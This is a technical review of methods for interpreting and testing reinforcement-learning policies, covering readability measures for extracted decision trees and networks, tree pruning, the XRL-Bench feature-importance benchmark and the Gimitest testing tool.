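Programmers usually store a fitted policy as an object from a software library and get an action from it with a single command. This hides the arithmetic, and the time each action takes depends partly on how the library works. In the INTERPRETER paper, trees with 64 tests took an average of 236 microseconds per action as objects from scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, but 79 microseconds as plain Python programs. Timing the library version against another kind of policy would therefore measure scikit-learn as well as the tree.

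Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy before measuring it. They rewrite it as a Python program in which each operation appears explicitly and runs in sequence, without array operations or graphics processors. Their example is a linear policy for Mountain Car. With $x$ for the car's position and $v$ for its velocity, the unfolded program computes three scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_0 &= 0.969x-30.830v+0.575 && \text{(push left)}\\
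y_1 &= -0.205x+22.592v-0.63 && \text{(do not push)}\\
y_2 &= -0.763x+8.237v+0.054 && \text{(push right)}
\end{aligned}$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. When the car is near the bottom of the valley at $x=-0.5$ and rolling left at $v=-0.02$, the scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. When the car is rolling right at the same speed, they are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. The policy mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up the swing. A reader can work this out from three lines of arithmetic, but not from a command that only returns "0" or "2".

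To find out whether unfolding was necessary, Kohler and colleagues measured the classic-control copies with and without it, over 100 episodes on the same processors. Without unfolding, policies of the same class nearly always got similar scores, even when they had very different numbers of parameters. Those scores can't be a good measure of readability, since people find trees of some sizes easier to read than others. With unfolding, the scores reflected size.

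Unfolding cannot give a single size for a program with a loop whose length depends on the state, because the unfolded version changes from step to step. None of the four classes in the study has such loops, but many hand-written controllers do.

### Time and size as stand-ins for a reader

Simulatability is a person's ability to work through a policy by hand. Kohler and colleagues take two senses of the word from an essay by Zachary Lipton (2018). The first is how hard it is to compute a single action from a given state, which they measure by the time the unfolded program takes to produce an action. The second is how hard it is to read the whole policy, which they measure by the policy's size in bytes.

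The two senses can rank the same policies differently. A full decision tree for Lunar Lander that is six levels deep has 63 tests and 64 leaves, but a reader needs only six comparisons to find an action. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and four actions needs 64 multiplications to choose an action, but the whole policy is 12 formulas containing 76 numbers. So the tree is easier to follow for one state, even though the network is shorter to read in full.

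Trees had shorter measured inference times than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. The first result agrees with user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than models made of equations. The second agrees with Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to grasp as a whole than a very deep tree.

Inference time and size in bytes are still crude measures. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person with a pencil finds multiplying much harder, so inference time probably understates the advantage of trees. If the bytes are those of the program's text, extra decimal places and the indentation of nested branches increase a policy's size without making it much harder to understand.

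### Which copies earned the most

Kohler and colleagues averaged each copy's return over 100 episodes and rescaled it so that a random agent scores 0 and the source scores 1. They summarised the scores of many copies with an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, if eight copies scored 0.02, 0.10, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00 (invented numbers), their ordinary mean would be 0.72 and their interquartile mean about 0.91.

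The interquartile mean summarizes a typical copy well because a few extreme scores can't distort it. But it hides the two copies that failed almost completely, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning to use a copy. The paper also plots the fraction of scores above each level, a type of plot that does show failures.

Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on classic control and MuJoCo, as the theory of compounding errors suggests. Behaviour cloning was not run on the Atari games. The typical copy came close to its source in classic control, with interquartile means of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, but the best imitation method reached only about 0.3 on MuJoCo and 0.2 on Atari. These figures pool all 15 configurations, including trees with four nodes, so some copies did much better.

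The evidence on VIPER's weights is mixed. Q-DAgger did better than plain DAgger on the Atari games in 2025, but the INTERPRETER paper had earlier found little difference between them on Atari Pong for trees of the same size. The results could differ because the 2025 Atari sources were DQN agents, whereas those in the INTERPRETER paper were PPO agents, which have no Q-values of their own. However, the 2025 Atari result comes from only five repetitions.

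No policy class was best on every task. Small networks tended to earn the highest returns in classic control, and trees in the Atari games. To compare return with readability, Kohler and colleagues picked the best copy of each class for each task, unfolded it and ran it for another 100 episodes. The rerun matters because the top scorer among many copies usually owes part of its score to luck. A network offered the best combination of return and readability on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. The more complex copies failed to solve Pong, possibly because simpler policies are less prone to overfitting.

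### Seaquest and the size of the state

None of the selected copies solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 dimensions, but fairly readable copies solved Pong, with 20 dimensions, and half-cheetah, with 17. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that readable policies are hard to find when the state is large.

However, "solved" doesn't mean the same thing in every task. The threshold was 2,000 points for Seaquest and 3,000 for half-cheetah, and the researchers say they lowered some thresholds that seemed too strict. The zoo's half-cheetah agent scored almost 8,900 in another study, so a copy of it can count as a solution with about a third of the original's return.

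The INTERPRETER paper also gives reason to doubt that Seaquest is out of reach. It compared trees with their sources instead of a fixed score. Across eight Atari games, including Seaquest, trees with 64 nodes matched or surpassed their sources on six and had comparable scores on the other two. Removing quantities that never change before fitting cut Seaquest's state from 172 to 54 dimensions and substantially improved the trees across the games. The 2025 result for Seaquest may therefore be due as much to how the state was described as to the game itself.

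To find out which features of a task predict readability, Kohler and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to their measurements. It gave each feature a share of the total importance, and the shares add up to 100:

| Feature of the task | Importance for inference time | Importance for size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of state dimensions | 80.87 | 35.52 |
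| Length of the source's episodes | 11.39 | 9.28 |
| Source's return | 1.51 | 16.80 |
| Source's return minus the threshold | 1.15 | 17.37 |
| Remaining three features | 5.08 | 21.03 |

Much of the first row follows from arithmetic, because every added dimension in a linear map or a network means more multiplications for each action. Importance also measures only how useful a feature is for prediction, and with 16 tasks a flexible model can come close to identifying each one individually. The table suggests that the number of dimensions matters and should appear beside any readability score.

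### Five hundred random queries

Kohler and colleagues also compared their measures with the time needed to check a policy formally. In each check, a solver searches a given range of states for one in which the policy chooses an action from a given range of actions. For Lunar Lander, a check could test whether the policy ever pushes the craft downwards when it is close to the ground.

Nobody knows how to write a set of queries that covers every risk, so the researchers generated 500 at random for each environment. They reported times only for queries where the solver proved that no state satisfies the query, which is the desired result when the query describes a dangerous action. They also left out the trees, which need a different solver. On four MuJoCo tasks, networks that scored worse on readability took longer to check, and the paper describes the relationship as exponential.

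This result makes the two measures more credible as measures of computational complexity. It doesn't show that they predict what people understand, because inference time, size and checking time all grow as a network gets larger. The queries are also much weaker than Bastani's proof for toy Pong, which followed the ball for 40 steps, because each query covers only one decision and not what happens afterward.

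### Pruning a tree while watching its return

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a 2026 preprint by Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic, starts with a large tree and cuts it down instead of fitting trees of several fixed sizes. It uses agents from Stable Baselines3, the INTERPRETER extraction method and a benchmark inspired by the 2025 protocol, and it measures readability by the number of leaves.

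The best of its three pruning methods works like this:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge any two neighbouring leaves that now give the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average return.
4. Accept the edit if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
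5. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

A rarely visited node may still prevent a crash, so the return check in step 4 is essential. If $R_0$ is the original tree's return and $R_{i-1}$ that of the last accepted tree, the next tree must score at least

$$R_{\min,i}=\min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_0-\Delta\big),$$

where $\Delta=\delta|R_0|$ is the largest loss allowed in one step and $\Phi=R_0-(1-\phi)|R_0|$ is a floor. The user chooses $\delta$ and $\phi$. Suppose $R_0=200$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\phi=0.8$, so that $\Delta=10$ and the floor is 160. After a tree that scored 185, the next one needs 175. After one that scored 165, it needs 160 because of the floor. If a lucky edit raises the score to 230, the next tree needs only 190, so one good result can't block all further pruning.

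The pseudocode in the paper's appendix takes the smaller of $R_{i-1}-\Delta$ and $\Phi$, whereas this formula from the main text takes the larger. Taking the smaller removes the floor, so in the example a tree that scored 165 could lead to one that scored 155, then 145, and so on. Anyone repeating the study has to choose which rule to follow.

The trees before pruning had up to 1,024 leaves. These are some of their average returns:

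| Task | Source | Extracted tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

Whether two of these trees solve their tasks depends on the threshold. Ringer and Tokic required a return of −200 for Pendulum and 1,500 for the walker, while the 2025 study required −400 and 2,000. The Pendulum tree solves its task only under the 2025 threshold, and the walker tree only under Ringer and Tokic's.

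Pruning could shrink some trees enormously. These are selected steps for Lunar Lander with continuous actions, where the engines have variable thrust:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread (±) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the original tree's return with 3% of its leaves. It scored above the 200 points that count as a solution, but the trees with 31 and 33 leaves did not. If each average came from 100 episodes, as in the 2025 protocol, it would have a standard error of roughly 9 to 16 points, so some of the 32-leaf tree's lead may be due to luck. A fresh set of episodes, like the rerun in the 2025 study, would help to settle this.

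The acceptance rule also doesn't compare the edited tree with the source policy. An edit that makes the craft land in a completely different way is acceptable as long as the tree still scores well enough. The log of edits shows how a large tree became a small one, but each edit may have moved the tree further from the source policy.

### A copy that beats its source

The ordinary Lunar Lander tree scored 233 points, while its source scored 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the source may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalises better. In the INTERPRETER paper, trees also consistently outperformed their PPO sources in classic control, sometimes with as few as 16 nodes.

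If the tree and the source always chose the same action in the same state, they would have the same expected return, so a real advantage of 84 points must come from states in which the tree acts differently and better. There may be only a few such states. For example, the tree could agree with the source 99% of the time and differ only in the last moments before landing. It would then be a good controller but a poor description of the source, because it would leave out the behaviour that explains the source's low score.

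The source agent's score of 149 in the pruning study is in doubt. The zoo's published card for the same agent, Stable Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, lists an average return of 233.56, almost exactly what the tree earned. The published figures don't explain the difference between the agent's two scores.

The way the agent chose its actions may be one cause. A PPO policy gives a probability for each action, and the agent can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. Sampling could easily lose the agent points just above the ground. A tree that perfectly copied the most probable action would then outscore a source agent that sampled, without having corrected anything in the policy. A different version of the environment or software could also lower the score.

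If 233 is the right figure for the source, the tree earns the same return. It could do so with either high or low fidelity to the source, so a protocol has to measure fidelity separately.

Neither study reports fidelity. That omission is reasonable if the copy is meant to replace the source, but serious if the copy is meant to describe it. Choosing the copy with the highest return can even favour a poor description. If the source earns 149 points, the 2025 protocol would select a copy that earns 233 over one that earns 150, although the second might reproduce the source almost perfectly.

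The omission would be easy to fix, because the source is a stored network that can give an action for any state. One could query it at every step of the 100 evaluation episodes and count how often the copy agrees. Another 100 episodes with the source in control would measure the copy's fidelity on the states the source visits. The results should also record the version of the environment and whether the source drew its actions at random.

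Someone who wants only a good replacement could skip imitation and train a tree directly for reward, as Topin and colleagues did. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) tested that approach in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* and found that training consistently failed, even on very simple tasks with known optimal trees.

They attribute this to missing information, since the agent must choose its next test or action without seeing the full state. On tasks where this restriction hid nothing relevant, the same kind of training did find optimal trees. For now, imitation is often still the more practical way to get a small tree, even for someone who cares only about return.

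### The missing test with readers

Neither the 2025 study nor the pruning study tested its measures of readability on people. Kohler and colleagues rely on agreement with earlier user studies. This is somewhat circular, because they justify unfolding by saying that the scores would otherwise contradict those studies, then count agreement with such studies as support for the method. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that leaf count may be a poor guide, since a larger tree with familiar quantities can be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure ones.

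In the INTERPRETER paper, nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four extraction methods and gave INTERPRETER's the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. But the methods differ in many ways besides speed and size, so the ratings don't show whether either measure predicts understanding. A high rating also doesn't prove that someone can work out what a policy will do.

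A direct test would measure how long people take, and how many mistakes they make, when they work out the action for several states from unfolded policies of different classes and sizes. The same people could then predict how the agent would behave over a whole episode. If inference time is a good measure, it should predict performance on the first task. Size might predict performance on the second. The zoo's agents and the unfolding procedure would supply most of the material.

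## XRL-Bench: a shared benchmark for explanations of single actions

An extracted policy gives an action for any state. A feature-importance explanation covers much less. It takes one action that the agent chose in one state and gives each part of the observation a number for how much it mattered. In February 2024, Xiong, Hu and colleagues at the games company NetEase published *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing methods that produce such explanations. ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning.)

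*XRL-Bench* presents its benchmark as the first unified framework of its kind. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) had already compared the fidelity of several methods on Atari agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, but XRL-Bench covers more kinds of environment and method.

### Environments, explainers and evaluators

XRL-Bench has three modules. The first contains six games, each with a trained policy and a stored set of states and actions from that policy's own runs:

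| Environment | Agent's input | Actions | Stored state-action pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dunk City Dynasty (online basketball) | 520 numbers | 52 | 18,889 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4 | 219,392 |
| Cart-pole | 4 numbers | 2 | 125,228 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 numbers | 2 | 129,248 |
| Breakout | 84×84 image, 3 channels | 4 | 3,776 |
| Pong | 84×84 image, 3 channels | 6 | 4,000 |

The basketball agent learned with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. The others are DQN agents. The data for the first four games come as CSV files and as MDPDataset objects, a format from the offline reinforcement learning library d3rlpy. The image data come only as MDPDataset objects.

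The second module contains seven explainers, five of which also work on images. The third contains five measures for scoring the explainers. Users can substitute their own policy, data, explainer or measure without rewriting the rest.

### What an explainer returns

For a lander that fires a side engine while tilting, an explainer might return 0.6 for the angle, 0.3 for the speed of rotation and almost nothing for the other six inputs (invented numbers). The seven explainers get such numbers in different ways:

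- **Perturbation Saliency and SARFA** alter a feature and measure how the policy's output changes. SARFA gives less weight to features that also affect the other actions.
- **TabularLIME** fits a simple model to the policy's behaviour close to the state in question.
- **Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP** work backwards through the network to divide its output among the inputs.
- **TabularSHAP**, the team's own method, first trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent, then explains the ensemble.

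The "SHAP" methods approximate Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output from adding that feature to a group of features already known, averaged over all possible groups.

These numbers can show that a policy works for the wrong reason. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers added pixels to Atari screens as hints of an expert's next move. The agent played well, but importance maps showed that it was relying on the hints.

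However, the numbers can't be used to choose an action. Knowing that the angle mattered in one state isn't enough to predict what the lander will do at a different angle, and explaining the next state requires querying the policy again. TabularSHAP does extract a policy as an intermediate step, but that policy is an ensemble of trees too large to read. The explanations describe the ensemble, so they apply to the agent only where the two behave alike. The paper doesn't report how often the ensemble and the agent choose the same action.

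Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, try to turn importance scores into a readable policy. They compute Shapley values for many states, group similar sets of values, find points on the boundaries between groups, and map those points back to states. They then query the agent for its action in each state and fit a decision tree to the answers. For Ms. Pac-Man, this gave 36 boundary points, one for each pair of the nine actions. The features came from a neural network that compressed the screen to 16 numbers, so the first split in one tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The tree is small, but a reader can't tell what feature 12 means.

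### Four measures of fidelity and one of stability

In XRL-Bench, fidelity means that the features an explainer marks as important do affect the agent's choice, not that two policies agree. The benchmark tests this by altering features and checking what the agent does.

The first measure, AIM, sets the $k$ most important features to zero and counts how often the action stays the same:

$$\mathrm{AIM}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\pi(m_k(s_i))=\pi(s_i)\},$$

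where $m_k$ is the masking operation. AUM does the same with the $k$ least important features. Each final score is the area under the curve as $k$ varies. A good explainer has a low AIM and a high AUM.

PGI and PGU add a little random noise instead of setting features to zero:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,|f(s)-f(s')|\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for the chosen action, and $s'$ is the state with noise added to its $k$ most important features. PGU is calculated the same way, but with noise added to the least important features. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

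The unfolded Mountain Car policy from the previous section is small enough to test by hand. At position −0.5 and velocity −0.02, its three scores are as follows:

| Input | Push left | Do not push | Push right | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | Left |
| Velocity set to 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0.44 | Right |
| Position set to 0 | 1.19 | −1.08 | −0.11 | Left |

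An explainer that ranks velocity first does perfectly in this state when $k=1$, because masking its top feature changes the action and masking its bottom feature doesn't. An explainer with the opposite ranking fails both tests.

When noise is added to a feature, the feature's measured importance depends on the size of the shift. A shift of 0.01 in velocity changes the score for pushing left by 0.31, and the same shift in position changes it by only 0.01, so velocity looks about 32 times as important. But velocity has a much narrower range than position, and if each feature shifts by 1% of its own range, velocity looks only about 2.5 times as important. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shifts of 1% of the range for continuous features and warns that importance scores from shifts of different sizes can't be meaningfully compared.

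The fifth measure, RIS, is about stability. It finds the largest relative change in the explanation $e$ for a small relative change in the state:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(s)=\max_{s'\in\mathcal{N}_s}\frac{\big\|(e_s-e_{s'})/e_s\big\|_p}{\max\big(\big\|(s-s')/s\big\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_s$ is a set of states near $s$, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better, but an explainer that returned the same numbers for every state would get a perfect score of 0. Stability is therefore useful only if the explainer also does well on fidelity.

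### Which explainers scored best

TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons on the four non-image games. These are some of the results:

| Explainer | Lunar Lander AIM ↓ | Lunar Lander AUM ↑ | Cart-pole AIM ↓ | Cart-pole AUM ↑ | Cart-pole PGI ↑ | Cart-pole PGU ↓ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
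| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP had a large lead on cart-pole, but in the basketball game its AIM was 0.214 and TabularLIME's was 0.215. On Flappy Bird, TabularSHAP was the only explainer whose AIM was lower than its AUM. For the other six, masking the "important" features changed the action less often than masking the "unimportant" ones, so reversing their rankings would have improved their scores.

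The noise tests rank the methods differently. On cart-pole, TabularSHAP came first of seven on both masking measures but sixth on PGI and fifth on PGU. Noise on the features it ranked as unimportant had a larger effect than noise on those it ranked as important. Across the eight PGI and PGU comparisons, TabularLIME came first in four, the gradient methods in three and TabularSHAP in one.

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests for this, saying that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical framework. But the tests their method won set features to zero, which is also a perturbation and usually a bigger one, so the same doubt applies to them. They also ranked each explainer's features by raw value and by absolute value, and kept the better result. The two rankings are identical for SARFA and Perturbation Saliency, which never give negative values, so others effectively had an extra attempt.

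On images, the gradient methods did best overall, with DeepSHAP ahead on AIM in both games. The Pong scores are hard to interpret because AUM was between 0.148 and 0.169 for all five explainers, about what one would expect from picking among six actions at random. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients were generally the most stable. TabularSHAP was fast, taking 0.003 seconds per explanation in the basketball game, compared with about ten seconds for GradientSHAP and TabularLIME.

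The most persuasive evidence for TabularSHAP may be a case from another NetEase game, *Naraka: Bladepoint*. A computer-controlled fighter kept making two ordinary attacks before using a special skill, where an expert would make one. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced the input to a bug that kept the fighter from being registered as on the ground after an attack, and fixing the bug solved the problem. There was no comparison with engineers working without the explanation, so it's unclear how much time it saved.

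### States the agent could never meet

The main weakness of these tests is that an altered input may not be a possible state. The altered input in the Mountain Car example was possible, since a car at rest near the bottom of the valley is a normal starting position. But if a lander is at rest on the pad, setting both leg-contact values to zero describes a craft that sits on the ground without touching it. Random noise could also change a contact value from 0 to 0.03, when the only possible values are 0 and 1.

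The network has never had to handle such inputs, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it normally chooses. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), earlier work showed that this effect alone can account for an explainer's apparent fidelity. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting abnormal inputs to agents, sets state values to zero to simulate failing sensors and describes the result as strongly out of distribution. XRL-Bench uses much the same operation to identify what matters in normal play.

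Zero is also a meaningful value in many environments. A lander with an angle of zero is upright, so masking the angle of an upright lander changes nothing, even if the policy relies heavily on it. The masking tests can therefore favour explainers that pick features with values far from zero.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the supposedly important features from all the data and retrain the network before measuring its performance. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar to the network, but, as they acknowledge, the retrained network is no longer the one that the explainer described. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that the retrained network can use useful features that the original may have ignored, so its performance may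 hold up even if the explanation was right. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead proposes fine-tuning the network on randomly masked inputs and keeping the masks in the test similar to those in training. This takes less computation than retraining, but it still changes the network.

For a study of one particular agent, it seems better to leave the policy alone and choose more realistic replacements. Qian and colleagues do this when they calculate Shapley values. If $C$ is the set of known features and $s_C$ their values, the policy's output with the rest missing is

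$$v(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s'),$$

an average over complete states that fit the known values, weighted by how likely the agent is to be in them. A fidelity test could draw its replacements from the same distribution. This requires a good estimate of that distribution, and it has trouble with features that go together. If height and speed already imply that the legs are touching the ground, "removing" the contact values changes almost nothing, even if the network relies on them.

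Another option is to change the game's state and have the game render the new screen, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen did in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). In Breakout, importance maps light up around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. When they moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not follow consistently, so they concluded that it doesn't generally show that the tunnel causes the agent's behaviour. This approach needs a simulator with an editable state.

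Realistic inputs still wouldn't show which of several explanations is right. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested three attribution methods on neural networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the input that a method ranked most important changed about half of all decisions, and the three methods' averages were within two percentage points of each other. Yet the methods disagreed about which kinds of input mattered. As a control, the study repeated the test on networks with random weights. In one case, the share of decisions that changed fell from 49% to 12%, so most of the effect depended on what the network had learned.

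### From single actions to whole episodes and repairs

XRL-Bench doesn't seem to have become a standard. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs*, describes it as a benchmark for feature importance only and says the field still has no unified way to compare methods. Of the 238 papers that the survey places directly in the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. The survey covers papers up to 2024, so this count can't show whether XRL-Bench has since changed how often papers make such comparisons.

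Perturbation is still the usual way to measure fidelity, but researchers often measure its effect on the agent's performance instead of on a single action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the common procedure, which is to remove the features, moments or training data that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how far performance falls. Removing the non-critical ones should make little difference. Unlike AIM, this procedure accounts for how much a changed action lowers performance.

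*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) applies this idea to robot policies that take images and language as input. It replaces the input blocks that an explanation ranks highest, reruns the whole task from the same starting state and records whether the robot succeeds. Its own method scored 0.810 (higher is better), a simpler method that leaves out one block at a time scored 0.780, and a random ranking scored 0.278. The test clearly separates both methods from the random ranking, but the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap.

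A more ambitious proposal is to measure whether an explanation helps someone fix an agent, as in the *Naraka* case. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a benchmark called EvalXRL in which a language model tries to repair deliberately broken agents. One agent, for example, reads temperatures that are 5°C too high. If $P$ is the agent's performance, the repair score is

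$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. An explanation method gets credit only for the improvement over a repair attempt without it. Suppose a lander scores 50 when broken and 250 when working properly. If the language model gets it to 200 with an explanation and 170 without one, the repair scores are 0.75 and 0.60, and the explanation's contribution is 0.15.

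This would put importance scores and extracted trees on the same scale, which XRL-Bench can't do. EvalXRL lists both as candidate methods. The result would depend partly on how well someone had packaged each method for the language model, and an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. So far EvalXRL is only a design. Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse than having none, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

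## Gimitest: one interface for several kinds of test

Explaining a single action is most useful when that action led to a failure, so someone has to find the failures first. Most methods for finding them come with their own code, environments and assumptions. Some need to set the state in which an episode starts, some need to change what the agent observes, and others need access to the agent's network. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, examined the code of MDPFuzz, a well-known testing method, and found a separate copy of the search program inside each task, which made the method hard to apply to new tasks.

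Simulators also differ in small ways that matter to a tester. In OpenAI Gym, each step returns one flag that marks the end of an episode. Its successor, Gymnasium, has separate flags for episodes that end by themselves, as in a crash, and episodes that run out of time. A test written for one can therefore handle the end of an episode incorrectly in the other.

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that runs several kinds of test through one interface. The user supplies a trained policy, an environment and a testing method, and the tool runs the tests and records the results.

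### Wrapping reset and step

Gimitest relies on two functions that common simulators share. `reset` starts a new episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes the agent's action, advances the simulation and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode is over. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents such shared abstractions as the library's main feature because they let many training algorithms work with many environments.

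Gimitest puts a wrapper around both functions, so the tester's own code runs just before and just after each call. The tester can fill in eight functions: four "configuration" functions, which change something, and four "test" functions, which check something. They run in this order:

| Order | Around `reset` | Around `step` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Test | Configuration |
| 2 | Configuration | Test |
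| 3 | Original `reset` | Original `step` |
| 4 | Test | Test |
| 5 | Configuration | Configuration |

For example, the tester can give the lunar lander an initial push by setting the force in the configuration function after `reset`. A test function after each `step` can then check for a crash. The tester can also distort the agent's observations in the configuration function after `step`. This function runs after the crash check, so the check uses the simulator's true result.

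The same order can cause trouble after `reset`. The test function runs before the configuration function there, so it checks the default start instead of the tester's custom one. A check on the custom start has to wait until the first step.

A logger attaches to the test object in the same way. It stores each step's state, action, next state and reward in a database, along with anything else the tester wants to record. The *Gimitest* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows a basic set-up for cart-pole that adds only four lines to an ordinary script.

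The wrapper also works with PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments. In Connect Four, Gross and colleagues varied the column of player one's first disc. The trained player two always won when that disc was in column 0, 3, 4 or 6, and lost when it was in column 1, 2 or 5.

### Metamorphic testing

A simple test oracle may not show whether the policy caused a failure. If a cart-pole episode starts with the pole leaning steeply, the pole may fall whatever the policy does. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) defines a bug as a state in which the policy does worse than it could have, and notes that recognising one is as hard as finding the best plan.

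Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two runs. *MetaSpace* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that move through physical spaces, illustrates it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 still knows that it must equal the sine of $\pi-1.3$, so a program that returns different values for the two is wrong.

In general, let $P$ be the program and $P(x)$ its run on input $x$. A metamorphic relation has the form

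$$\forall x,y:\quad r_i(x,y)\implies r_o\big(P(x),P(y)\big),$$

where $r_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $r_o$ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For the sine function, $r_i$ is $y=\pi-x$ and $r_o$ is equality. A pair that satisfies $r_i$ but violates $r_o$ proves that the program is wrong. Satisfying both proves little, since a program that returned 0 for every input would pass the sine test.

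Hasan Ferit Eniser and colleagues adapted this to policies in a 2022 paper at the software-testing conference ISSTA. Here $r_i$ means that $y$ is an easier version of $x$, and $r_o$ means that a policy that succeeds from $x$ also succeeds from $y$. If the policy succeeds from $x$ but fails from $y$, the failure was avoidable, because the policy solved the harder version.

Gross and colleagues applied the method to cart-pole and made starting states easier by reducing the pole's angle from the vertical. In an invented example, a policy that balances the pole from 8 degrees but drops it from 5 has a bug. They found more than 100 such bugs, typically with larger or negative starting angles and positions. They don't report how many pairs of states they tried, so the failure rate is unknown.

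These verdicts depend on the easier version actually being easier, but a smaller angle may not make the pole easier to balance if it is already rotating. A pole that leans 8 degrees to the right and is swinging back may slow down near the vertical, while one that leans 2 degrees and swings back at the same speed will pass the vertical and continue to the left. Some of the bugs could therefore be false alarms, unless the starting speeds were close to zero.

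Finding good relations also takes work. Eniser and colleagues designed theirs by hand for three simple games. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* generates them automatically, but only in classical planning, where a formal description of the problem is available.

A relation can also concern the agent's actions instead of its success. Gross and colleagues suggest that a lander should use more thrust when gravity is stronger, and *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) expresses domain knowledge as relations between states and actions. Such a test can flag odd behaviour before a crash, but it can also flag a policy that breaks a plausible rule and still lands safely.

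### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing changes what the agent observes but not the real state, as a faulty sensor or an attacker might. The tester looks for small changes that make the policy choose a different action.

The linear Mountain Car policy from the section on 40,000 extracted policies shows how this can happen. At position −0.5 and velocity −0.010, its score is 0.40 for pushing left and 0.35 for pushing right, so it pushes left. If a sensor reports the velocity as −0.008, the scores become 0.34 and 0.37, and the policy pushes right. At a velocity of −0.030, an error of the same size wouldn't change the action.

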